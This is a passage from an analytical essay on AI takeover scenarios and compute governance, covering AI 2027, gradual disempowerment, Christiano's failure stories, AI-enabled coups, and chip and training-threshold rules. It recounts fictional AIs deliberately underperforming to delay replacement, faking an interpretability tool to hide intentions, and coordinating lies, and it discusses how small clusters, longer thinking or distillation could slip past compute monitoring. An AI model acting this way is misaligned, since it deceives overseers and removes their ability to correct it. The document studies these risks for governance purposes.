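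The method works only if something can tell which answers are best. Tests can show whether code works, but it may take months to find out whether an experiment was worth running. The skill of choosing experiments, which AI researchers call "research taste", therefore improves more slowly. Agent-2 has about as much of it as a below-average scientist at OpenBrain, and Agent-3 still needs people to supply some of it. OpenBrain uses its fast coders to build training exercises for Agent-3. In these, a thousand copies get an internet connection, a few hundred chips and a research problem, and are rewarded for impressive results.

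In September 2027, the story moves from more and faster AIs to better ones. A single copy of Agent-4, running at human speed, is better at AI research than any person. The plot needs this because, as the first table shows, the research speed-up grows 12.5-fold between March and September, while the total amount of AI thinking grows only 2.5-fold, from 6 million human-equivalents (200,000 copies at 30 times human speed) to 15 million.

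In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that AI can make research at most about 25 times as fast without superhuman judgement. Beyond that, they think, the shortage of compute for experiments means that OpenBrain has to choose its experiments better than any human could. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate a 25-fold speed-up, from 900 times the labour, for a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher but is 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the company's staff. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts its simulations from almost the same point, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally capable AIs at 30 times human speed.

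Anything above 25 has to come from quality. The forecast gives 250 for a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000 for an AI that is far better than the best human at every mental task. Reaching these figures would take a very large improvement in research taste. If experiments stay the same size, better taste helps only by avoiding useless ones. Going from 25 to 250 would then require the best human-level researchers to be wasting at least 90% of their compute, and reaching 2,000 would require almost 99%. A waste rate of 99% would be extraordinary, even though most experiments may well teach researchers very little.

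A better mind could also learn the same things from experiments that use much less compute. Agent-4 does this by working out how neural networks function, starting with tiny ones, because this research takes a lot of thought but little compute. Once it understands its own workings, it rewrites much of itself as readable code. The result, Agent-5, is smarter than Agent-4 and also cheaper and faster to run, so better thinking gives OpenBrain more speed and more copies.

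Kokotajlo and Lifland measure quality by the value of a researcher's labour. If the company's best researcher is worth ten median ones, one copy of their superintelligent researcher is worth 100 researchers as good as the best. This measure is convenient for a forecast, but it treats a better mind as equivalent to many lesser ones. It leaves out the things that Bostrom's quality superintelligence can do and no crowd could do in practice.

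### The first form plus time

AI 2027 puts a timeline on Bostrom's claim that all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach. If fast, numerous AI coders can eventually build a superintelligence, then the takeover requires those coders plus enough time and compute. It may still need a brilliant AI at the end, but nobody has to build that AI directly.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the time by asking how long each step would take human researchers alone, with no increase in compute for training, and then how much faster it would go with AI.

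| Step | Years for humans alone (80% range) | Speed-up at the start | Speed-up at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5× | 25× |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25× | 250× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250× | 2,000× |

AI 2027 also gives a 15% chance that the first step takes no time, because the first superhuman coder already has the other skills. The central estimates add up to 118 years of human research, which the rising speed-up compresses into about one year. That one-year figure depends heavily on the speed-up continuing to rise. If a shortage of compute held it at 25 times, the last two steps would take about four and a half years. At a constant 5 times, all three would take nearly 24 years.

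The forecast's ranges are wide enough to fit almost any outcome. Its 80% range for full superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, even assuming that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Since December 2025, the forecast has carried a warning that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that the slowest step in research limits the whole process, so one skill that AIs lack could hold everything back. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid part of this objection by defining a superhuman AI researcher as one that matches the best humans at every part of the job. The disagreement is then about when such a system will exist. A company might have AIs that excel at nine-tenths of research for many years before it has one that can do the rest.

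The missing skill might also need a new idea rather than more training. AI 2027 gives this a 30% chance at the first step. For instance, a scientist may need to learn from very few examples in a way that a coder does not. AI 2027 guesses that humans would need 2 to 15 years to solve such a problem.

Research may also get harder faster than the researchers improve. Suppose the first generation of AI took 12 months to build, and each generation does twice as much useful research per month as the last. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next three take 9, 7 and 5 months. If each needs three times as much, the next two take 18 and 27 months. A shortage of chips can also slow progress. If doubling research labour raised output by only 20%, the next two generations would take 15 and 19 months, even if each needed only 1.5 times as much research as the one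 before.

Sample runs of METR's model fall between these cases. Software improves very fast as AIs take over the research, but not explosively, because growth is slower than exponential and each doubling takes longer than the last.

The delays that limit Amodei's geniuses, such as slow-growing cells, matter less here. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that AI research avoids most physical obstacles, such as the time needed to build factories, because it all happens inside a data centre. Those obstacles apply again once the AIs want to change the world outside it.

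A takeover can also fail even if the research succeeds, because the better mind may not share its builder's aims. In AI 2027, Agent-4 plans for Agent-5 to serve it, but must first learn how to give an AI the goals it intends, a problem that OpenBrain's staff have not solved. Until then, Agent-4 has a reason to delay its replacement, and it deliberately does worse at some of the research that would lead to one.

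### Which form wins

Agent-5 has all three forms of superintelligence, but the visible part of its takeover uses very little of them. It gives officials excellent advice, brokers favours between senators and becomes a colleague nobody wants to lose. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and strategy as "a typical corporate lobbyist". They chose ordinary persuasion because they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into doing whatever it wanted. Having many copies matters more here, since separate copies can advise Congress, the cabinet and the generals at the same time.

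The hidden part of the takeover needs a better mind. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts. The tool gives correct results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's intentions are harmless. Without this kind of deception, Agent-5's lobbying would probably fail, because OpenBrain's staff are already suspicious.

Speed contributes least to the takeover. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans could have kept control, yet the killing starts only in mid-2030. Agent-5 considers an early coup too risky because people could still switch it off, and it cares more about reliability than speed. Waiting also gives it time to build robots, and by the end of 2028 its factories produce a million a month.

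The other ending shows how much the plan depends on the copies acting together. In October 2027, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain then locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies exchange thoughts, forcing them to write to each other in English. When researchers isolate older versions of the model and ask each about its past work, the versions contradict one another. Each copy is still a better researcher than any human, but because the copies can't coordinate their lies, they soon reveal the plan, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

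### How far the loop had got by 2026

Real companies were using AI to do AI research by 2026, but it had sped them up only modestly. In April, Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended safety research problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents shared findings on a forum and recovered 97% of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

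Two people work about 80 hours in a normal week, so the agents had roughly ten times as much working time. Nine agents running in parallel could have finished in about four days. This is good evidence that using more agents can speed up a research project. It is weaker evidence about research taste, because the problem came with a score the agents could use to check their progress.

Gains across a whole company are harder to measure. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in output in 2026, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate of the boost from Mythos Preview was fourfold, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high.

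Anthropic's Risk Report in August is more sobering. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not twice as fast. The bottleneck formula would predict this. If AI made part of the work four times as fast and the total speedup stayed below two, that part was less than two-thirds of the work.

It is also close to the story's pace, since OpenBrain's speed-up rises from a factor of 1.5 to 2 during 2026, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of research. The speed-up then grows much faster in the story, reaching 3 in January 2027 and 10 by June.

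In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, with about 30,000 agents running. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean faster research, because Claude could lead projects that people would have finished just as soon.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he interprets OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing that its models can do only about 15 minutes' worth of work at 80% reliability. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated that if the trend kept accelerating, AIs could reach the same reliability by March 2027 on software tasks that take a skilled person years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because research tasks are harder to specify and check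 than software tasks, but the gap is enormous.

Even AIs that are very capable researchers might not speed up AI progress much. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how likely growth in effective compute was to accelerate threefold. They put the chance at only about 20%, even if tests showed AIs beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects.

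The scenario's forecasters graded their own predictions in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the expected pace. If that pace continued, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027, and Agent-4 around the end of 2028.

AI's help to researchers scored much lower, at 17%. A reply on the blog Second Thoughts, written from the graders' side, attributes this mostly to a change in the graders' estimate of how much AI was helping to begin with. AI Futures Project concedes that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, because it published the scenario before a METR study found that AI tools had slowed developers down. But revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted.

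AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) had already revised the mechanism. Its forecast for when AI takes over all coding is three to five years later than the earlier model's, largely because it assumes that AI helps research less before that point. This revision matters more than the grade, since the early speed-ups are supposed to bring the later ones closer.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they would expect longer gaps between the later milestones if the superhuman coder took longer to arrive, because a hard first step suggests that the others are hard as well.

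## Gradual disempowerment: AI that is merely adequate, cheap and everywhere

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out an alternative to the sudden takeovers that most writers on AI risk describe. Companies, governments and ordinary people hand over work and decisions because AI handles them more cheaply, until the institutions that run society can manage without people. No AI has to deceive people or even want power, whereas in *AI 2027* Agent-5 has to deceive its builders before it can take over.

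The argument for gradual disempowerment starts from why institutions serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are part of the explanation. But a state also needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs workers and customers, so even a selfish ruler or owner has some reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. AI that can do the same work weakens that reason.

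### How institutions stop needing people

In the economy, a firm that replaces staff with AI cuts its costs, and its competitors have to follow or lose business. Another copy of an AI can be started in moments, while a person takes years to train. Students and employers who expect AI to replace workers invest less in human skills, so AI becomes the better choice sooner. Managers then let AI decide what to buy and where to invest, because waiting for a person causes delays. As wages shrink, people spend less and have less influence over what companies make.

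Culture changes in a similar way. Stories, beliefs and customs have always depended on people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out. When AI writes much of the news and entertainment, keeps people company and responds to what other AIs produce, ideas can spread whether or not they are good for people.

A state that collects its taxes from AI companies and polices its streets with machines depends much less on its citizens' consent. Its laws may also grow so complicated that only AI can follow them. Elections could continue, but the winners would understand less and less of what the state was doing.

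These changes reinforce one another. AI-run companies have the money to lobby for lighter rules, and AI-made media can make those rules seem normal. Voters who want to slow automation would usually turn to the government, which by then may rely on the same companies for revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people may grow richer while their influence shrinks, from an absolute one, in which they can no longer get what they need to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute loss in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they cannot afford basic necessities. It classifies the risk as unintentional and dependent on many AIs, and rates the competence those AIs need as "variable".

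### Christiano's slow decline and sudden failure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described a similar decline in 2019. In the first part of his essay *What failure looks like*, the decline comes from goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test thousands of ways of getting Bob to vote for Alice and count which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her is much harder, because nobody can score the answer.

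Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. Police forces with AI might reduce reported crime by hiding their failures and discouraging complaints. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers persuade them, falsely, that their money is changing the world. For a while, people notice such problems and patch them. Eventually the patching becomes too complicated for people to reason about, and they hand that over to AI too. Many people really are getting richer in the meantime, so there may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

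The second part of the essay describes a sudden failure. Training tries out a huge number of ways for an AI to behave, and some may amount to seeking influence. Such an AI would do well in training, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. It would be useful and look harmless for years. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might leave people unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. At that point the influence-seeking systems would have no further reason to behave, and their failures could set off others. Christiano also describes a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order and find that nothing obeys it.

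The sudden failure requires a more capable AI than the slow decline does. Christiano writes that people can suppress influence-seeking only while they have some advantage in knowledge over the systems they are checking. An AI that hides its aims for years therefore has to outthink its overseers, at least about itself. The slow decline requires no such concealment. A police force that reports falling crime, for example, is doing what its managers rewarded.

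### How good does the AI have to be?

Kulveit and colleagues often assume that AI becomes more competitive than people at almost everything. This need not require superior minds, because employers consider price as well as quality. Suppose an insurance clerk costs $40 an hour, handles ten claims an hour and makes a mistake on 2% of them, while an AI handles ten claims for $2 and makes mistakes on 5%. If each mistake costs the insurer $100, the total cost per claim is $6 with the clerk and $5.20 with the AI, so the insurer saves money by using the AI even though it makes more mistakes.

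If a mistake costs $1,000, however, the clerk is much cheaper, at $24 per claim against $50.20 for the AI. Merely adequate AI would therefore replace people first in jobs where mistakes do little damage. That is a problem for the gradual disempowerment scenario, because generals, judges and senior officials hold much of the control that people would need to lose, and their mistakes do great damage.

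This would probably protect human control less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, institutions often don't suffer from their own mistakes. A benefits agency that wrongly refuses claims may even save money. Second, a minister can keep the job while AI writes the briefings, drafts the options and reports on the results. Most of the minister's influence then depends on what the AI leaves out.

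AI agents can already do shorter software tasks for far less than an engineer costs. If chip capacity keeps growing as fast as Epoch AI expects, there could be as many AI copies as people of working age, about five billion, sometime between about the end of 2027 and the end of 2031, though manual work would also need robots.

Speed hardly matters in this scenario. An insurer gains little if a claim takes a second instead of a minute, and it can handle more claims by running more copies of the AI.

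However, many ordinary copies can make a whole system better at something than any of its members. Suppose a campaign writes 1,000 versions of a message and shows each to 10,000 people. On average 1% of people respond, and the versions' true response rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The version that does best in the test will have a true rate of roughly 1.6%, which makes the campaign about 60% more persuasive without anyone understanding why the message works. The manipulation that Christiano fears improves in this way, through trial and error on a scale that people cannot match. His slow decline therefore ends with something like a narrow collective superintelligence at persuasion, even if each AI in it is mediocre.

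### Seizing power with very few people

Cheap AI workers could also help a handful of people take control deliberately. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines this risk. Anyone seizing power has always needed many others to go along with it. The Soviet hardliners' coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament.

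Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could deploy AI that is loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that others then trust and use widely. Or a few people, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole access to abilities that help with a coup, such as hacking or weapons design. The table shows roughly what the AI would have to supply.

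| Whose cooperation a coup needs | What AI could supply instead | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Control of drones and robots | Loyalty, then numbers |
| Officials who run taxes, courts and services | Competent administrators | Numbers |
| Informers who watch for opposition | Readers of messages and camera footage | Numbers |
| Strategists, hackers and weapons designers | Plans, break-ins and new weapons | Skill |

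Davidson et al. consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields covered by the last row. Such AI would make a coup easier, but past coups succeeded with human planners and existing weapons. A group that already controls part of an army mostly needs the rest to obey, so loyal AI of ordinary skill might be enough. A group starting from outside the state would depend much more on the AI's skill.

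Copies of one model are also probably less likely than people to split over an order. If a plot needs 50 human commanders and each has a 95% chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 obey is only about 8%. If copies of one model control all 50 units and receive the same order, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all obey stays close to 95%. Human armies are a safeguard partly because soldiers decide separately. Nearly all of the longer-standing agents joined the Hugging Face attack, which suggests how weak that safeguard could be among copies.

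The same uniformity could protect a country if developers trained the model to refuse to help with coups. Plotters would then have to retrain it or steal a version without the restriction. Davidson et al. recommend that AI companies build in such refusals, check their systems for hidden loyalties and avoid giving any small group sole access.

A successful AI-enabled coup leaves a few people in control, whereas gradual disempowerment may leave nobody. But one can lead to the other. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI, because they could not easily use people to supervise it while seizing power from those same people. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. Gradual automation would also help plotters, because they can turn a robot army against their country only if it has already built one.

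### Could people change their minds?

Gradual disempowerment would be reversible if people could take their decisions back whenever they liked. Christiano doubted that they could in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees and argued that the resulting system would be much more powerful than humans and could clearly stop them from going back. In his scenario, almost everyone "doing anything in the world", counting the AIs, would oppose going back. The AIs could refuse because of their numbers and position, even if each one were quite ordinary.

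Going back to human workers could become very difficult even if no AI resisted, because people would have lost the skills. A hospital that stops training radiologists can switch off its image-reading AI at any time, but must then wait more than a decade for new specialists. If its suppliers and insurer have also stopped training people for work that AI now does, none of them can go back alone.

Competition between countries is supposed to keep any of them from opting out. Christiano expects states that slow automation to fall behind quickly, both economically and militarily. How quickly depends on how much automation adds to growth. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one keeps people in charge and grows 3% a year while the other automates everything and grows 4%. After ten years, the cautious country is only 9% smaller, which many voters would accept. If the rival grows 30% a year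 instead, it is ten times as large after a decade, and caution looks self-destructive. The larger gap would need either much better AI or a vast number of adequate AI workers, with enough factories and energy to put them to use.

Fear can create some of the same pressure before any such gap appears. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes, so rival states are likely to disagree about who is ahead. A government that overestimates its rival's AI may automate faster than the real balance of power requires.

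The strongest reason to doubt that competition would be enough to disempower people is that people can keep power without being useful. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and have a great deal of political influence. Governments could similarly tax AI companies and share out the money. But retired people live in states whose officials, police and voters are human and mostly expect to grow old themselves. Their example is weaker evidence about a state in which machines do the work of officials and police.

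Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. Several are harsh autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, remained one, and saved much of the income for its citizens. This suggests that institutions set up in advance can survive citizens' loss of economic leverage, although Norway still needs Norwegian police officers and civil servants. Competition alone therefore seems able to remove people's bargaining power, but they would probably keep control unless something else also changed, such as automated security forces, lost skills or very effective persuasion.

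### Would people really put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual accounts leave out much of what societies do when technology threatens them. He examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption build up until society collapses. He writes that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the people in them put up little resistance as catastrophe approaches.

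Jedlička adds that how people interpret events can affect what happens next. A bank fails if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money, even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, people may turn against AI because they blame it for lay-offs that bad business decisions caused. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the *expected* arrival of superhuman AI become strong enough to change how people develop or use it. Predictions of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

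Beliefs matter most when people organise around them. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. AI often displaces skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. The Writers Guild of America struck in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or freedom to it.

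Countries would also react differently. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' fear that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

These are good objections to the idea of a smooth decline, but the history is less encouraging than it looks. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the textile industry kept mechanising. Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The writers were in a stronger position because studios could not yet make programmes without them. A company loses nothing when workers it no longer needs go on strike, so people have the most leverage early on, when AI has done the least harm and Christiano expects the most disagreement about whether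 anything is wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain a revolt. This is a large assumption, and Jedlička complains that they discuss conflict only in passing. The assumption also brings their scenario close to an AI-assisted coup, because someone must already have built machines that obey the authorities against the public. If no such force exists, the system would have to persuade people not to resist, and persuading organised opponents might take more skill than trial and error can produce.

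Some people may defend AI without being persuaded to. Jedlička describes a study in which children bonded strongly within days with home robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security while their mothers were away. If simple machines can do this, AI companions of ordinary ability could win many sincere defenders. Other people may feel that such machines limit their freedom and resist them more strongly, so the net effect is uncertain.

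Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely any of these reactions are, and he accepts that they might not be enough. Events could follow the gradual accounts for years before unrest breaks out, and a government that crushed the unrest might entrench the existing order for decades. His critique makes a quiet decline seem less likely, but it doesn't settle who would win the fight.

### How far replacement had gone in 2026

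Compared with most other workplaces, AI has probably replaced more human work at AI companies, because staff there know the tools well and get early access to them. Even at Anthropic, where Claude was writing most of the code in 2026, people still supervised the research that Claude led. Most other employers are presumably further from doing without human workers.

In some places, though, people were making fewer and quicker decisions. The operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, left most of the work to Claude and made only a few quick decisions. Oversight was also starting to depend on AI, since the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on one of the models involved to read most of the transcripts. Christiano warned in 2019 that checks on AI would have to be automated too, and would then be open to the same influence-seeking as the systems they check.

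Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, union bargaining and attempts to spoil training data as forms of resistance to AI, but judges that current protests are too small to halt its spread.

Most of these changes were still reversible. Anthropic's engineers could go back to writing code by hand, though more slowly, because most of them learned to program before AI could do it for them. Engineers who start work in 2030 may never have had to learn.

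## Rules on computing power and which form of advantage they can detect

To prevent a takeover, a government would first have to notice that an AI was gaining a dangerous advantage. Most rules and proposals use compute as the warning sign, because advanced chips are expensive, come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. But a large population of AIs, a very fast AI and a better AI use chips in different ways, so a rule that detects one may miss the others.

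### How much hardware each form takes

Epoch AI's 7 million worker-equivalents would run on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 workers per chip. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, but an eight-chip server can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts because it also powers processors, memory and fans. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or roughly 1.4 including cooling for the building. The workforce would therefore need about 0.67 gigawatts, which is about what 560,000 American homes use. This is probably an overestimate, since newer chips do more work per watt. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has the computing power of about 180 H100s and draws around 130 kilowatts, which would cut the total to about 0.4 gigawatts.

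Running one very fast copy takes far less computing power than running many copies. In Erdil's model of Nvidia's chips, GPT-4 generates text fastest on 173 H100s, which together have about as much computing power as a single Blackwell rack. The price per token is high, but the total cost is tiny.

A better model needs one large training run. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to an outside estimate. At a third of their theoretical speed, 175,000 H100 chips would take about 100 days to do that much computation.

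| Advantage | Example | H100-equivalents | Power at 1.4 kW each | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 7 million worker-equivalents | 480,000 | 0.67 gigawatts | As long as they work |
| Speed | GPT-4 at 7 times human speed | 173 | 0.24 megawatts | As long as it thinks |
| Speed | A 70-billion-parameter model at 28 times human speed | 26 | 0.04 megawatts | As long as it thinks |
| Quality | Training a model like Grok 4 | 175,000 | 0.25 gigawatts | 100 days, once |

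A trained model is a file. With a trillion parameters at one byte each, it takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run it on other chips. The developer can also use the 175,000 training chips to run about 2.5 million worker-equivalents the next day. A better model therefore takes a lot of compute to train but is easy to move, while running many copies takes compute for as long as they work.

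### The European Union's training threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on criteria such as test results and the number of users.

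Grok 4's estimated training compute is 50 times the threshold, so the law easily covers models that are better because of a very large training run. It covers an advantage in numbers much less well, because it counts only the compute used for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was already using about 10^25 FLOP a day to run its models in 2025. A day's work by 7 million worker-equivalents therefore takes about as much compute as a training run that triggers the law. A company could go from 70,000 worker-equivalents to 7 million, or make each copy ten times as fast, without crossing the threshold again.

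The rule also applies late. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that it requires oversight only once a company deploys the model in the EU. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its best models internally for months before the public hears of them. On Ord's reading, a European regulator would have no power over these models while they do the research that leads to superintelligence.

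Other governments have made much the same choice. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), researchers increasingly agree that training thresholds still work as a first screen but aren't enough on their own, and they want separate rules for the compute that developers use to run models.

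### MIRI's proposal to inspect the chips

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a much stricter proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

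The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Further training of existing models would be banned above 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4's training would have used 500 times the main limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from January 2025, would have used about four times the limit.

A second limit, on hardware, would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Chips would count toward the same total if they are in the same building, have fast links between them or work on the same job. A similar limit would apply to their total memory. A single Blackwell rack would be well over the chip limit. At a third of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP but six years to reach 10^24, so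 a banned run on unmonitored hardware would be too slow to be practical.

The hardware limit would give inspectors a good estimate of the most AIs a company could run. OpenAI, for example, would have had to declare its whole stock of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which it used 480,000 to run models. But the treaty would not cap the number of AIs. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones, and running existing models would stay legal.

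Monitoring computing power would do little to detect a speed advantage. By Erdil's formula, a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 H100s can write about 220 tokens per second, which is almost its top speed and about 26 times the speed of human thought. A cluster that small could stay outside the monitoring system. The same 16 chips could instead run about 230 worker-equivalents at Epoch's median estimate, though its range runs from 13 to 10,000. A large population spread over many small rented clusters would be harder to find than one in a single data centre.

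Groups of copies could also keep improving under the treaty by organising themselves better, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did without any change to their parameters. The treaty's restrictions on AI methods cover those that change a model's parameters, and Scher and colleagues explicitly exclude prompting.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan works only if the halt comes early enough. They write that if someone has already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe by running, governments would have to control the running of AI models as well as their training, which would mean more invasive measures. The timing of a halt has become more pressing since they wrote this, as GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardest cyber range shows. Breaking into a test network is far short of a catastrophe, but a treaty signed now would leave much stronger models in use than one signed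 in November 2025.

### What power use, satellite images and chip records reveal

Scher and colleagues expect governments to find chips by combining sales records, power use, satellite and thermal images, inspections, whistleblowers and spying. These methods work quite well for large sites. A 0.25-gigawatt data centre takes a long time to build, needs its own substation and a lot of cooling equipment, and turns nearly all its electricity into heat that thermal cameras can detect.

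These signs measure the size of a site but give little information about its use. The 175,000 chips in the table could be training a new model or running 2.5 million workers, and the building would look much the same from above. The day a developer switches from training to running workers may be the most important day in Karnofsky's scenario, but satellite images would probably show nothing unusual.

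A fast copy is very hard to detect from its power use. The 173 chips for GPT-4 draw about as much power as 200 American homes, which is ordinary for a commercial building. A stolen model file uses no power until somebody runs it.

Chip records fill some of the gaps. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments can track new ones from the factory. Existing chips are harder to trace. Some people argue that governments could ignore them because new chips will soon make up most of the world's compute, but Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share. They also want inspectors to have physical access at first, because they don't trust remote checks on chips whose location is unknown.

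Large sites may become less necessary. Ord notes that training benefits greatly from having all the chips in one place, whereas a company can easily run its models across many locations. Training may spread out too, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, needs less communication between machines than earlier kinds of training (*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, 2025). In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher say that rival countries can probably see each other's AI projects fairly well today because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

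### Thinking longer instead of training more

A developer can also avoid a training threshold by letting a smaller model think for longer. Ord suggests a rule of thumb for language models:

effective training = training + 0.7 × extra thinking

Both are in powers of ten. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is ten times under the EU threshold. If it uses 10,000 times as much compute as usual on each answer, that is four powers of ten, which count as 2.8. The model would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, about 60 times over the threshold. (Ord rounds this up to 10^27.)

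The factor of 0.7 is a rough average, and Ord cautions that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of extra thinking can pass. Performance also plateaued in some of the tests on mathematics problems. But he adds that AI companies were raising the plateau quickly. OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Someone might also apply an even larger factor to a few important tasks at little total cost.

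Longer thinking takes a very large amount of compute when it is used widely. With 10,000 times as much compute per worker, the 480,000 chips that OpenAI used to run its models would support about 700 worker-equivalents instead of 7 million.

Amplified thinking takes so much compute that MIRI's hardware limit is more useful here than its training limits. An unmonitored 16-chip cluster can run 230 workers, but if each used 10,000 times as much compute, the whole cluster would need about 43 days to produce one day of a single worker's output. Operators who wanted amplified thinking at a useful pace would need far more than 16 chips, so they would have to use a monitored site. The inspectors there might not object, however, because the chips would only be running an existing model.

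Rules could also count the compute used at run time, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes as prudent. Ord argues that a training threshold lets a regulator list the potentially dangerous models, but if run-time compute counted too, the same model could be under the limit for one request and over it for another. He suggests covering models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, if their developers have trained them to benefit from long thinking, but says this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

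Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, creates a similar problem. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability with far less training, so a rule that counted only the small model's own training could miss the gain. MIRI's limit on extra training of existing models would restrict distillation to some extent.

### The same compute buys more every year

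Algorithmic progress weakens every fixed limit, even if nobody tries to get around it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how that would affect the limits in their proposal, assuming that 16 H100s run at a third of their theoretical speed.

| Years of progress | FLOP to match a model that needs 10^24 today | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster limit needed for the same protection |
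|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 6 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 2 years | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 8 months | 2 chips |
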